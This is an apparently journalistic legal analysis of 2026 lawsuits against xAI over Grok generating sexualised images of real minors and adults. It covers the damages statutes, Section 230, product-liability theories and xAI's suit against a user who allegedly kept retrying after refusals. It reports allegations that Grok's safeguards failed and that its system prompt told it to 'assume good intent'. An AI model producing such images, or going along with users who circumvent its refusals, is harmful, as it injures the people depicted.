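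The plaintiffs make several of these allegations "on information and belief", which means they think the allegations are true but lack direct knowledge. xAI's records could confirm or refute them if logs survive. The complaint names five image and video platforms as customers of xAI's Grok Imagine API, which xAI announced on 28 January 2026. Police had arrested the man a month earlier, so the plaintiffs have to show that his app had some earlier form of access. xAI's records could also settle that question.

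#### The federal damages statute

Three of the thirteen claims rely on 18 U.S.C. § 2255, often called Masha's Law. It covers anyone who, "while a minor, was a victim" of certain federal crimes and suffered personal injury as a result. A victim can recover either her actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs, and the court can add punitive damages. If she chooses the fixed sum, she doesn't have to put a dollar value on her distress. That sum is 200 times the minimum in the California likeness statute.

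The list includes child sex trafficking and several CSAM offences. The plaintiffs rely on three parts of another section, § 2252A, which make it a crime to do any of the following knowingly:

- produce an altered sexual image of an identifiable minor with intent to distribute it, or distribute such an image
- distribute CSAM
- possess CSAM

The complaint is inconsistent about how to count the $150,000. One paragraph describes it as a sum "per victim", but the demands for payment ask for it "per violation". The statute sets a single figure for an injured person and does not provide for multiplying it by the number of images. One plaintiff who joined in July alleges that a man made roughly 7,000 images of her. She would receive $150,000 on the first reading, but about $1.05 billion if each image counted as a violation.

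Even one payment per victim could be expensive in a class action. The proposed class covers everyone in the United States whose real images as a minor were altered with Grok into identifiable sexualised images, and the plaintiffs estimate that it has "at least thousands" of members. A filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office refers to more than half a billion dollars set aside for potential losses from these and other claims. At $150,000 each, $500 million would cover about 3,300 people, before any legal costs or other claims.

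The plaintiffs cite a precedent for compensating victims whose original photographs were innocent. In Doe v. Boland (2012), a federal appeals court upheld $150,000 for each of two girls after an expert witness altered stock photographs of them into sexual images to make a point in criminal trials. But the witness made the images himself and knew what they showed, while xAI's model generated images automatically and perhaps no employee saw them.

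#### What xAI knew, and when

The word "knowingly" is therefore the main obstacle. The plaintiffs argue that Musk and other decision-makers knew that an image model that could produce explicit pictures of adults could also produce explicit pictures of children. They say no filter can reliably separate the two, and that the other major companies therefore prohibited all sexual imagery. If they are right, a safer design was easy to identify, although it would also have blocked lawful adult content.

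But knowing that some users will commit crimes is different from knowing about a particular image. US courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge when a defendant strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. The plaintiffs would need internal evidence of that, such as an employee's warning or a decision not to scan for CSAM.

The dates make it harder for the plaintiffs to show what xAI knew when these images were made. One plaintiff's images date from before 6 December 2025, and the man was in custody by the end of that month. The plaintiffs cite an xAI employee's reply to a complaint about altered pictures of children, but he wrote it on 1 January 2026. Musk's jokes about bikinis also came after the images were made.

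Earlier statements by Musk and xAI remain as evidence. In August 2025 Musk defended Spicy mode by comparing it to the contest between the video formats VHS and Betamax, apparently a reference to the wider choice of pornography on VHS. In a system prompt published on 6 November, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. That wording is damaging in a case about teenage girls, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that the instruction applied to image requests from an outside app, since it came from a prompt for the chatbot.

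The complaint overstates its case in alleging that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards. It lists system prompts against abusive content as one such safeguard, but also says that Grok "purportedly" had an instruction not to create CSAM. The stronger argument is that the instruction was inadequate.

#### The trafficking claim

The plaintiffs also sue under a federal trafficking law. A business can be liable under this law if it knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that it knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the CSAM offences require.

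Other parts of this claim are harder to prove. Child sex trafficking involves a commercial sex act, one for which somebody gives or receives something of value. The plaintiffs treat making and trading CSAM as that act, but the alleged offender altered photographs, and no sex act with these girls took place. The plaintiffs must also show that xAI took part in the venture. A fee from an app maker shows that xAI benefited, but does not by itself show that xAI joined in what the app's customer was doing.

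### July: Stability AI, new plaintiffs and the missing images

On 7 July the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint. It added two plaintiffs whose images came from Grok's own app, according to Lieff Cabraser. Their claims don't have the middleman problem, because xAI dealt directly with the men who made the requests.

The amendment also made Stability AI a defendant, which created a difficulty for the original three plaintiffs because each company can now argue that the other's model made a particular picture. In March their lawyer Annika Martin had argued, in a statement published by Lieff Cabraser, that without xAI the content "could never, and would never, have existed". The amended complaint, quoted by NPR, attributes the images to an app that "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Both companies could have contributed, since an app can use several models.

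The server argument does not fit Stability AI, so the case against it has to take a different form. Its Stable Diffusion models are open-weight, which means other people can download them, run them on their own computers and remove restrictions. Stability AI generally does not see the requests or hold the results.

The plaintiffs focus instead on Stability AI's design decisions. They allege that the company trained early versions of its model on a dataset known to contain CSAM, then added stronger restrictions to a later version and removed them when that version proved unpopular. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", and that it had "implemented robust safeguards".

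One of the new plaintiffs, now an adult, says a man used a childhood photograph of her to generate the roughly 7,000 images. xAI sent one report about her to NCMEC, in February 2026. She alleges that the report contained the original, lawful photograph but none of the generated images, and that it omitted the internet address that could have helped locate the man. Investigators repeatedly asked xAI for the address. Her lawyers say the company did not answer and that this delayed the investigation for weeks.

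She presents this as part of a pattern. The plaintiffs allege that by early 2026 NCMEC had found 90 per cent of xAI's reports unusable by the police because they lacked information about the user. In another lawsuit, xAI says it made more than 73,000 reports in 2026 and that they led to at least 244 arrests, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, but neither figure measures how many reports the police could use.

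An incomplete report may not have broken the law, because the reporting statute leaves much of a report's content to the company's discretion. NCMEC wrote in March that many companies leave out useful information because the law does not require it. The plaintiffs' claim of negligence based on the reporting statute requires a legal violation, and they cannot assume that the omissions amount to one.

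The report may be more useful as evidence of what xAI knew. Once xAI had flagged a request involving this plaintiff's photograph, it had reason to examine the account. If the man generated more images after that date, she could argue that xAI knew what he was doing and let him continue. If he had already made them all, the poor report might explain why it took so long to find him, but not how he was able to make the images.

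xAI could also argue that she does not qualify for the $150,000 under § 2255, because the statute refers to a person who was a victim "while a minor" and Grok made these images when she was an adult. Section 2252A(f) lacks the "while a minor" wording and lets any person "aggrieved" by a CSAM offence sue for compensation. It does not offer the fixed sum, so she would have to prove her losses.

xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

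### Further suits in Arkansas

Another group of claims began on 23 July, when Potts Law Firm (2026) announced a suit in Arkansas on behalf of a child's family. The family alleges that someone used real photographs of the child to generate CSAM with xAI's technology. The person under investigation faces several felony charges.

By its fourth suit, Potts Law Firm was also naming X Corp., the company behind the social network, according to a later release from the firm. These families are suing individually, so they do not have to persuade a judge that thousands of people were harmed in similar enough ways, but each must pay for and prove its own case.

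### The August suit over training

On 26 August a survivor of child sexual abuse filed another proposed class action against xAI in the federal court for northern California. She is enrolled in a US Department of Justice programme that notifies victims when images of them appear in criminal cases. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok then generated new sexual images with her likeness.

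The suit also repeats the earlier theories, accusing xAI of designing Grok to turn photographs of identifiable people into sexual content and of publishing the results on X, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). The added training claim concerns conduct that could have taken place before any user typed a request. A company that collects and stores CSAM for training can be liable for possessing it, regardless of what its customers do later.

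She also alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own output. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes an alleged cycle in which Grok produces abusive images and xAI uses them to train it to produce more. Tech Times UK reports that the plaintiff relies on xAI's terms, which she says treat public X posts and Grok's output as training data by default. Such terms would show that xAI reserved the right to use the material, but not that any particular image passed xAI's filters and entered a training set.

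To prove the claim, she needs access to the training data. NCMEC keeps digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known CSAM, and an expert could compare them with the files xAI used. A match would be strong evidence that xAI held the image, but she would still have to prove that xAI held it knowingly. A generated picture that resembles her is weaker evidence, because a user might have uploaded an old image of her, and Grok could then reproduce her face even if the training data contained no pictures of her.

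She is asking for compensation and for an order that xAI stop generating, possessing or transporting such material. She also wants it to destroy the CSAM it has allegedly generated. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports that the class could include thousands of people.

Deleting the training images may not be enough, because a trained model does not store them as separate files, and removing the influence of one image can be technically difficult. If a court accepted her allegations, it might therefore have to consider whether xAI should retrain or withdraw the model, which would cost far more than deleting a dataset.

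### What each theory requires

| Theory and main suits | What the plaintiff must prove | How a deliberate user complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| **Defective design:** St. Clair, Doe, Doe 1 | Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused a kind of harm that product law covers | xAI can blame deliberate misuse. The argument is weaker if xAI could foresee that misuse |
| **Knowing profit:** Doe 1 | xAI knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture that it knew, or should have known, involved trafficking | A user's payment shows a benefit, but not that xAI joined his venture |
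| **Publication:** St. Clair, Doe | xAI itself put the image before other people. For defamation, the image also conveyed something false about the plaintiff | The user asked for the image, but @grok posted it. If he shared a private image himself, xAI can say he was the publisher |
| **Possession or production:** Doe 1 | xAI knowingly made, held or distributed CSAM showing an identifiable minor | The user knew what he had requested. The plaintiff must prove that xAI knew too |
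| **Training:** the August suit | CSAM was in the training data and xAI knowingly possessed it | He matters least here, but his upload could explain why an output resembles the plaintiff |

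## Whether US law treats a generated image as the user's or the company's

xAI's best chance of ending many of the American suits early is Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Whether it covers a picture from Grok depends largely on who created the picture. No US court has reportedly decided that for Grok's images.

Under Section 230, a user and a company can both be creators of the same content, in which case the statute protects neither. Even if Section 230 does not protect xAI, a victim still has to prove her claim, and xAI can argue that a user's misuse of Grok, rather than a defect in it, caused the harm.

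### Section 230 step by step

Section 230, formally titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". So a website is generally not liable for a defamatory comment that a reader posts, although a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints.

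Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists three requirements for Section 230 immunity: the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and the information must come from someone else.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bakery to an image generator and types "add a sign saying health inspectors closed this shop". The model adds a convincing sign. No inspector has ever closed the bakery, but the baker loses customers when the user shares the picture. She sues the AI company for defamation.

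The company can probably show that it provides an interactive computer service, because the definition covers any service that gives many users access to a computer server, including an online image generator. The statute also protects users, so a neighbour who only reposts the picture may have a defence, but this doesn't extend to the person who ordered the false sign, because he helped to create it.

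The baker's claim also treats the company as a publisher or speaker, since defamation means communicating something false. If she had instead sued the company for leaking her credit card number from its own billing records, Section 230 would not protect it.

The harder question is whether someone else provided the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". The user supplied the photograph and the sentence, while the model generated the lettering, the shadows and every other new pixel. Read literally, "in part" could make the company a creator too.

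Courts usually avoid a strictly literal reading of Section 230 because almost every website does something to the material its users post. Many instead apply a "material contribution" test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under this test, a company loses its protection if it contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful.

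The unlawful part of the bakery picture is the false statement about the inspectors. The user wrote that statement and the model only drew it, so the company has a reasonable defence. That defence would be much weaker if the user had typed only "make people stop coming here" and the model had generated the false statement.

### What counts as a neutral tool

Lawyers call a feature a "neutral tool" if it treats lawful and unlawful material the same way and does not add the unlawful part. A neutral tool can still be harmful, and its maker can still be to blame in a wider sense.

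The leading example is a case against Roommates.com, a website for people seeking roommates. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a federal appeals court protected the company from liability for an open text box where users could describe the person they wanted. The court did not protect it for search and email systems that it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Users might discriminate through either feature, but the company had built discrimination into the second.

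A company usually keeps its protection if it makes only small automatic changes to content. Google had removed spaces and changed the font in a search result that seemed to link a man to a case about indecency with a child, and the court held that Google had not contributed to the alleged defamation. But the website Accusearch lost its protection after it paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records, which it then sold. Accusearch had not written the records, but its payments were the reason they became public.

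#### The case for protecting xAI

Grok makes an image only when a user instructs it to. The user chooses the person in the photograph, uploads the file and describes the change. The same model also makes harmless edits, such as adding a hat to a dog. On this view, Grok is closer to the text box on Roommates.com than to that site's search system, and the unlawful purpose comes entirely from the user.

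The statute's wording helps xAI to some extent, because it protects providers of software that can "organize, reorganize, or translate content", and xAI could describe image editing as a kind of translation. The Congressional Research Service also cites an argument that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input", since its prompts and training data come from other people. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines that automatically suggested offensive search terms, reasoning that the suggestions reflected what other users and websites had written.

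xAI can also cite its consumer terms, which class Grok's output as the user's content, but a contract cannot decide who created a picture for the purposes of a federal statute.

#### The case against protecting xAI

The model generates almost everything in the finished image. In an ordinary photo editor, a person selects an area and decides what to do with it. When a user types a ten-word prompt for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the model sets more than a million pixels.

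Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this problem at a hearing in 2023. He said artificial intelligence generates material that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", according to GZERO Media. He was echoing the statute's list of what protected software may do. His remark does not bind any court, but it shows how courts could read the statute against AI companies.

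xAI also made choices that affected what Grok would produce. It trained the model, wrote its standing instructions and offered a sexual mode. The January *Class Action Complaint* cites an xAI employee who advertised that "Grok Imagine videos have a spicy mode that can do nudity". It also cites the company's launch announcement of 2023, which promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. These statements make Grok look less neutral about sexual content. They are less useful on consent, because a sexual picture of an invented adult can be perfectly lawful.

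Whether the law treats a sexual image as the user's or the company's may therefore depend largely on which part of the image makes it unlawful. The bakery picture is harmful because of a sentence the user wrote. When a user asks the model to undress a woman in a photograph, the request alone would not give her the same claim as the resulting image, and the original photograph was innocent. The harmful content appears only when the model draws a body that the photograph did not show. xAI could answer that an adult's image is unlawful because of whom it depicts and because she did not agree, and that the user chose her and acted without her consent. That answer is weaker for CSAM, where consent is irrelevant and the model supplies the sexual content.

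The images that @grok posts in public replies are the hardest for xAI to defend because they come from the company's own account, whereas a website normally hosts posts from other people's accounts. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) describes a related problem with fact-checking, in which X spreads a fake video and also offers Grok's answer about whether it is real.

X Corp., which runs the social network, might still argue that it only hosted the picture, because xAI is a separate legal entity and therefore "another" provider. Plaintiffs could reply that X Corp. invited the edit by building a button for it.

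### The rulings on Meta's advertising tools

The closest US decision on a generative tool concerns fake investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In Bouck v. Meta, investors said scammers had used the advertisements to draw them into a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. Some of the advertisements showed well-known financial figures apparently promoting private stock-tip groups. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for northern California refused to dismiss the investors' main claims on Section 230 grounds.

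*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes three tools that Meta offered advertisers. One chose an advertisement's format and layout. Another mixed an advertiser's pictures, text and sound into different versions for different viewers. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter images.

The Advantage+ Creative tool did the most to weaken Meta's defence. When a Reuters journalist asked it for an advertisement about earning 10 per cent a week, it repeated the offer and added lines about escaping a life of "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired such language, but wrote that it "is still the creation of Meta". He rejected the neutral tool argument because Section 230 lets a service structure what users provide, but not write new false statements for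 them.

On the same day, the judge reached the opposite result in Suddeth v. Meta, which involved the same kind of fraud. Two financial advisers complained that scammers had stolen their likenesses and that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but they did not allege that Meta's AI had helped write the advertisements. The judge found that the scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' likenesses and that Meta's distribution tools were neutral, according to Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

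Grok resembles the tool in Bouck when it generates a picture, while X resembles the tool in Suddeth when its feed shows that picture to more people. A victim therefore has a better chance of overcoming a Section 230 defense by suing over the making of the image than over how widely X spread it.

How much Bouck helps her depends on how another judge reads it. Goldman suggests it could remove protection from anything new a model produces. Under a narrower reading, the company is responsible only for unlawful details the user did not request. Even the narrower reading would cover a reporter who received a partly nude video without asking for nudity, but it might not cover a user who dictated exactly what he wanted.

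The Bouck decision has limited authority. The judge assumed that the investors' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that no other court has to follow the decision, including that of Judge Pitts, who is hearing the first San José class action in the same federal district.

On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the investors' case on other grounds, because a federal statute blocks many state-law suits that are really about securities fraud. The investors had defeated Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their case within the securities statute. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July. Victims of sexual images do not face this problem, but the dismissal makes it less likely that an appeals court will review what Seeborg said about AI.

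After the advisers in Suddeth amended their complaint, Meta asked the court on 21 May to dismiss it again, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

#### Can a company know what its software has seen?

Bouck also contains a finding that could matter to the Tennessee teenagers, who must show that xAI acted knowingly. Meta said it could not have known about the particular scam because software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge called this argument "confounding" and reasoned that Meta had chosen to use automated review and could not rely on that choice to deny knowledge. He thought the advertisements were so obviously false that a jury could infer Meta knew of the fraud.

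Tushnet objects that this punishes Meta for checking advertisements at all, since a company with no review would have faced less liability. Goldman criticises the judge for not explaining when a machine can be said to "know" something.

If xAI's filters scanned a picture and let it through, the teenagers could make the same argument, but it would be harder to win. The criminal statutes they rely on require knowledge of what the image shows, and a person's age is often less obvious than a promise of impossible profits.

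### Other decisions about AI and online content

Using AI does not by itself remove a company's protection. In Ryan v. X Corp., decided in December 2024, the federal court for northern California held that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. Crowell & Moring contrasts that ruling with Bouck and with Forrest v. Meta, an earlier case about advertising tools. The AI in Ryan judged material that users had written, while the AI in the Meta cases allegedly helped to make the material.

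In another case, a court treated a company as a creator because of how it combined information. LiveRamp, a data company, sold files on individuals through an online marketplace, and the court held it at least partly responsible for developing those files, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026). Courts could apply the same reasoning to AI companies when a model combines facts or pictures from many sources into something new.

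Some AI companies have not used the defence. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, did not raise Section 230 when a mother sued it over her son's death. A specialist told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots. The omission is weak evidence of that, since a company may leave out an argument for tactical reasons.

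Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) reports that Goldman suggested courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". The existing definition allows for more than one creator, but courts have not worked out how to divide responsibility between them.

### What has happened in the Grok cases

On 5 January 2026, while Grok was still posting altered images, Swift (2026) wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that the controversy would not necessarily be the one to settle how Section 230 applies to AI. It had not settled the question by early December.

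The known rulings in Doe v. X.AI concern procedure. In July the judge let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, as Kim reported. On 28 September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes a September ruling on delay, harm and the public interest, but quotes nothing on who creates a generated image.

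xAI does not appear to have pleaded Section 230 in any of the suits over Grok's images. It may still do so. Companies often raise the defence when they ask a court to dismiss a case, and xAI has spent much of its effort so far on where the cases should be heard and whether the plaintiffs can remain anonymous.

xAI's sister company, X Corp., relied on Section 230 in 2025 when it challenged a different Minnesota law, on political deepfakes, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*. That law restricts the spread of deepfakes, and X Corp. could say that its users had posted them. xAI cannot so easily describe itself as a host when its own model generated the image.

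Pleading Section 230 could also undermine xAI's free speech case in Minnesota. If Grok's pictures are the company's own expression, it is hard to argue that somebody else provided them. Conversely, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) argues that xAI merely supplies a tool with which users create their own speech, and xAI could quote that passage to support a Section 230 defence.

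### The exception for federal crimes

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, and it lists the chapter on the sexual exploitation of children among the laws it leaves unaffected. A federal prosecutor could therefore charge a company over CSAM whether or not the company counted as its creator, but would still have to prove the state of mind that each offence requires.

Section 230 can block criminal and civil liability under state law, and civil liability under federal law, according to the EFF (2019), a digital rights group.

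Victims' claims under Masha's Law are civil, even though they require proof of federal crimes. Courts have generally read Section 230's exception for federal criminal law as covering only prosecutions. If a court decided that Grok's user was the sole creator of an image, xAI could therefore try to use Section 230 to avoid the $150,000 award too.

A separate exception, which Congress added in 2018, lets a sex trafficking victim bring a federal civil claim if the underlying conduct was itself criminal sex trafficking. The federal appeals court that covers California has read this to mean that the website's own conduct must be criminal, which generally requires actual knowledge. Under that reading, the Tennessee plaintiffs could not rely on the lower "should have known" standard. They would not need the exception if they persuaded the court that xAI had helped create the images.

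| Claim against xAI | How Section 230 could affect it |
|---|---|
| Defamation over a picture that @grok posted | The claim treats xAI as the publisher, so the result depends on who created the picture |
| Commercial use of a person's likeness | The statute exempts intellectual property law, but California's federal appeals court limits that exemption to federal law, and these claims rest on state law |
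| CSAM in the training data | xAI has a weak defence, because the claim concerns files it allegedly kept for its own use |
| Incomplete reports to NCMEC | A claim over the duty to report does not necessarily treat xAI as a publisher |

### Suing over the design instead of the content

Plaintiffs can also use product liability to get around Section 230. They accuse the company of building a dangerous product, so their claim does not depend on treating the company as the publisher of what a user posted.

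In 2021 an appeals court allowed this approach in a case against Snapchat. The plaintiffs linked fatal car crashes to a filter in the app that displayed how fast a user was moving. The court rejected the Section 230 defence, and Snapchat settled in 2023, according to OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026). Also in 2021, the lawyer Carrie Goldberg brought a design case against Omegle, a video chat site that later closed under a settlement. She now represents Ashley St. Clair, The Verge reported.

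The Snapchat case is an imperfect comparison because a driver could crash while chasing a high speed reading even if he never posted the picture. Grok's victims complain about the picture itself, so xAI can argue that a claim about missing filters is really a claim about content. Plaintiffs can answer that the defect existed before any user wrote a prompt, and that xAI could have fixed it without reviewing what people later posted.

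Both sides can use a 2025 appeals decision about X Corp. The court let claims proceed over the company's duty to report CSAM and defects in its reporting tools, but held that Section 230 barred other claims. Google and TikTok soon cited the decision in a different product case, arguing that Section 230 still applies when a defect claim is really a complaint about moderation, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025).

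#### Is software a product?

Technology companies often answer product liability claims by saying that they provide a service, not a product. In the litigation over whether social networks are addictive, plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling, push notifications and missing age checks rather than the posts themselves, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). The trial judge looked at each feature separately instead of deciding whether an entire social network was a product.

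Garcia v. Character Technologies extended that approach to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot. She argued for strict liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if the maker was not careless. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes her claim that the harm to minors came from "their foreseeable use of such products".

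On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed much of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, rather than claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* describes that ruling as a signal to other AI developers.

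Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because the chatbot allegedly contained Google's technology. That could help the Tennessee teenagers, who blame xAI for a model inside another company's app. They would need to show that the model itself was defective, or that xAI took a substantial part in integrating it into the app.

The Garcia case never reached a jury. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it. The filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Garcia therefore remains an early decision by one trial judge in Florida. Other plaintiffs can use it as an example, but it does not establish that Character.AI was defective, and courts in California and New York do not have to follow it.

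### When misuse by the user is a defence

A manufacturer generally has to consider misuse of its product that it can reasonably foresee, but it does not have to prevent every misuse. For example, a furniture maker should expect people to stand on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb, but it need not expect someone to use the chair as a sledge behind a car.

A ban in the terms of service does not make misuse unforeseeable, and a specific ban suggests that the company had thought about the risk. Plaintiffs still need evidence that xAI could foresee this kind of misuse before Grok generated their images.

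The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes a warning in SpaceX's share prospectus that third parties "have in the past used, and may in the future use" the company's AI for improper purposes, including illegal content. But companies list many possible dangers to protect themselves from shareholders, and SpaceX made this disclosure in 2026, after the January image flood, so it would be stronger evidence in a case about images from late 2026 than in one about images from December 2025.

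#### What a safer design would cost

Design-defect claims often depend on whether a safer alternative was feasible, and xAI can respond that stricter safeguards would also block harmless requests.

The cost depends partly on how often people misuse the tool. Imagine a filter that stops 95 per cent of abusive requests but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of lawful ones, and a generator that receives a million requests:

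- If 1 request in 1,000 is abusive, the filter stops 950 abusive requests and wrongly blocks 9,990 lawful ones.
- If 400 requests in 1,000 are abusive, it stops 380,000 abusive requests and wrongly blocks 6,000 lawful ones.

A filter is easier to justify when misuse is common. The New York Times's January count found that at least 41 per cent of @grok's images were sexualised. Not all of these were abusive or unlawful, but the share makes it harder for xAI to argue that stricter controls on @grok would mostly have inconvenienced innocent users. That argument may be stronger for private use of Grok, for which there is no comparable public count.

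#### Crimes that come between the design and the harm

xAI can argue that the user's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. As with the burglar and the useless lock, the answer depends on whether that crime was the danger the missing safeguard should have prevented.

It may be enough for the plaintiff to show that xAI could foresee strangers using an image editor to make sexual pictures of real people, usually without showing that it could foresee a particular offender. The exact method matters more if an offender went to unusual lengths.

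Law professor Jess Miers told Reason that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" when they had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them. That view would help xAI in a case like Harwood's if the company's account of false identities and repeated refusals is true. It would help less where a user simply asked @grok to put a stranger in a bikini and received the picture in a public reply.

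xAI could also argue that a determined offender would have found another image generator, so that a refusal from Grok would have changed nothing. The argument is stronger for a user who already had an unrestricted model on his own computer. It is weaker for someone who acted on impulse after seeing the edit button under a photograph on X. The refusals that Reuters got from rival chatbots also count against it.

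## July 2026: xAI sues a user and critics say it is shifting blame

xAI described a determined offender of its own on Tuesday 14 July 2026, when it filed a 12-page complaint against Terry Wayne Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina. The company alleges that he used Grok to make sexual images of adults and children, and that he thereby broke the contract he had accepted as a user.

Harwood had not publicly responded when The Next Web covered the suit two days later. By early December, no news outlet appears to have reported an answer from him, a default judgment, a ruling or an outcome in his criminal case. Almost everything known about his use of Grok therefore comes from xAI, which is suing him.

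### The arrest and the criminal charges

Investigators arrested Harwood on 26 February, before xAI sued, after reports from NCMEC's CyberTipline led them to him, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's Office's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026). He faces eight felony counts of sexual exploitation of a minor, three in the second degree and five in the third, each carrying up to ten years in prison. The office announced three other arrests in the same statement, but the four cases are unrelated. All four men are presumed innocent.

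The charges overlap only partly with xAI's allegations. Investigators say Harwood possessed and distributed CSAM. They do not say how the files were made, and their announcement does not mention Grok. A jury could therefore convict him over files that came from somewhere else, which would not prove that he misused xAI's product. If prosecutors had to prove that he made the files with Grok, xAI could probably rely on the conviction, because civil courts generally do not let a convicted person dispute facts that the criminal case necessarily decided.

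The announcement also does not name the company that sent the reports. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* cites an Ars Technica report that xAI assisted in the arrest.

### What xAI says Harwood did

Harwood allegedly opened his accounts under false identities. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026) reports that xAI accuses him of using two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 to upload ordinary photographs of many people. xAI says Grok repeatedly refused his requests but he kept trying. According to the complaint, one of the photographs Grok refused to sexualise showed a clothed girl aged about 10 or 11.

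It is less clear how often he allegedly succeeded with photographs of minors. Reuters reports that he "tried" to generate explicit images from pictures of adults and minors, and that he created sexual images of adults. But in a passage Techdirt quotes, xAI alleges that he "manipulated Grok to create CSAM". The company also accuses him of distributing such material.

If Grok refused every request involving a child, the safeguards held in those cases. Harwood might still have broken xAI's rules by asking, but there would be no generated images of children to sue over. If Grok did produce such images, xAI can allege a more serious breach, and the children in them have evidence that xAI's safeguards failed.

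The dates also matter to xAI's argument that users had been warned. The complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's 3 January warning, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). By that date, Harwood had allegedly been using Grok in this way for almost four weeks. xAI says he also continued after it strengthened its safeguards in January, and his last alleged use came five weeks after X announced stricter limits on the @grok account. But those limits did not cover private use of Grok's app and website.

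### What xAI is asking for

xAI wants the court to declare that Harwood broke its terms of service, as Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported for CNN. According to Quartz (2026), it is also seeking damages and a permanent injunction to keep him off Grok. In addition, it wants him to cover its costs if his alleged victims sue the company, relying on the indemnity clause in its terms.

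If Harwood accepted the terms and did what xAI alleges, the breach is easy to show. The rules quoted in the complaint prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons", "sexualizing or exploiting children", and using Grok to violate someone's privacy or right of publicity.

The loss is harder to prove. xAI says Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage", but a risk of being sued is not yet a financial loss. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, found no sign in July that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI. It would be hard for xAI to attribute damage to its reputation to one man's private use, because millions of sexualised images appeared publicly on X during the same period. xAI may be able to prove smaller losses, such as the cost of investigating his accounts.

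The amount also affects whether a federal court can hear the case. The reported claims rest on state contract law, and federal courts can normally hear such claims between parties from different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The value of the injunction can count towards that figure, so xAI need not prove it has already lost $75,000.

xAI can close an account without an injunction, but someone who has used false identities can open another. If a court had banned him from Grok, opening a new account could put him in contempt of court, for which a judge could fine or jail him.

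#### The court and the judge

xAI filed the case in the Wichita Falls division of the Northern District of Texas, where it went to Judge Reed O'Connor. Masnick calls him Musk's "favorite judge". In 2024 O'Connor allowed X's lawsuit against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, to proceed. xAI's terms send disputes to courts in northern Texas, which explains the choice of district but not the choice of Wichita Falls within it.

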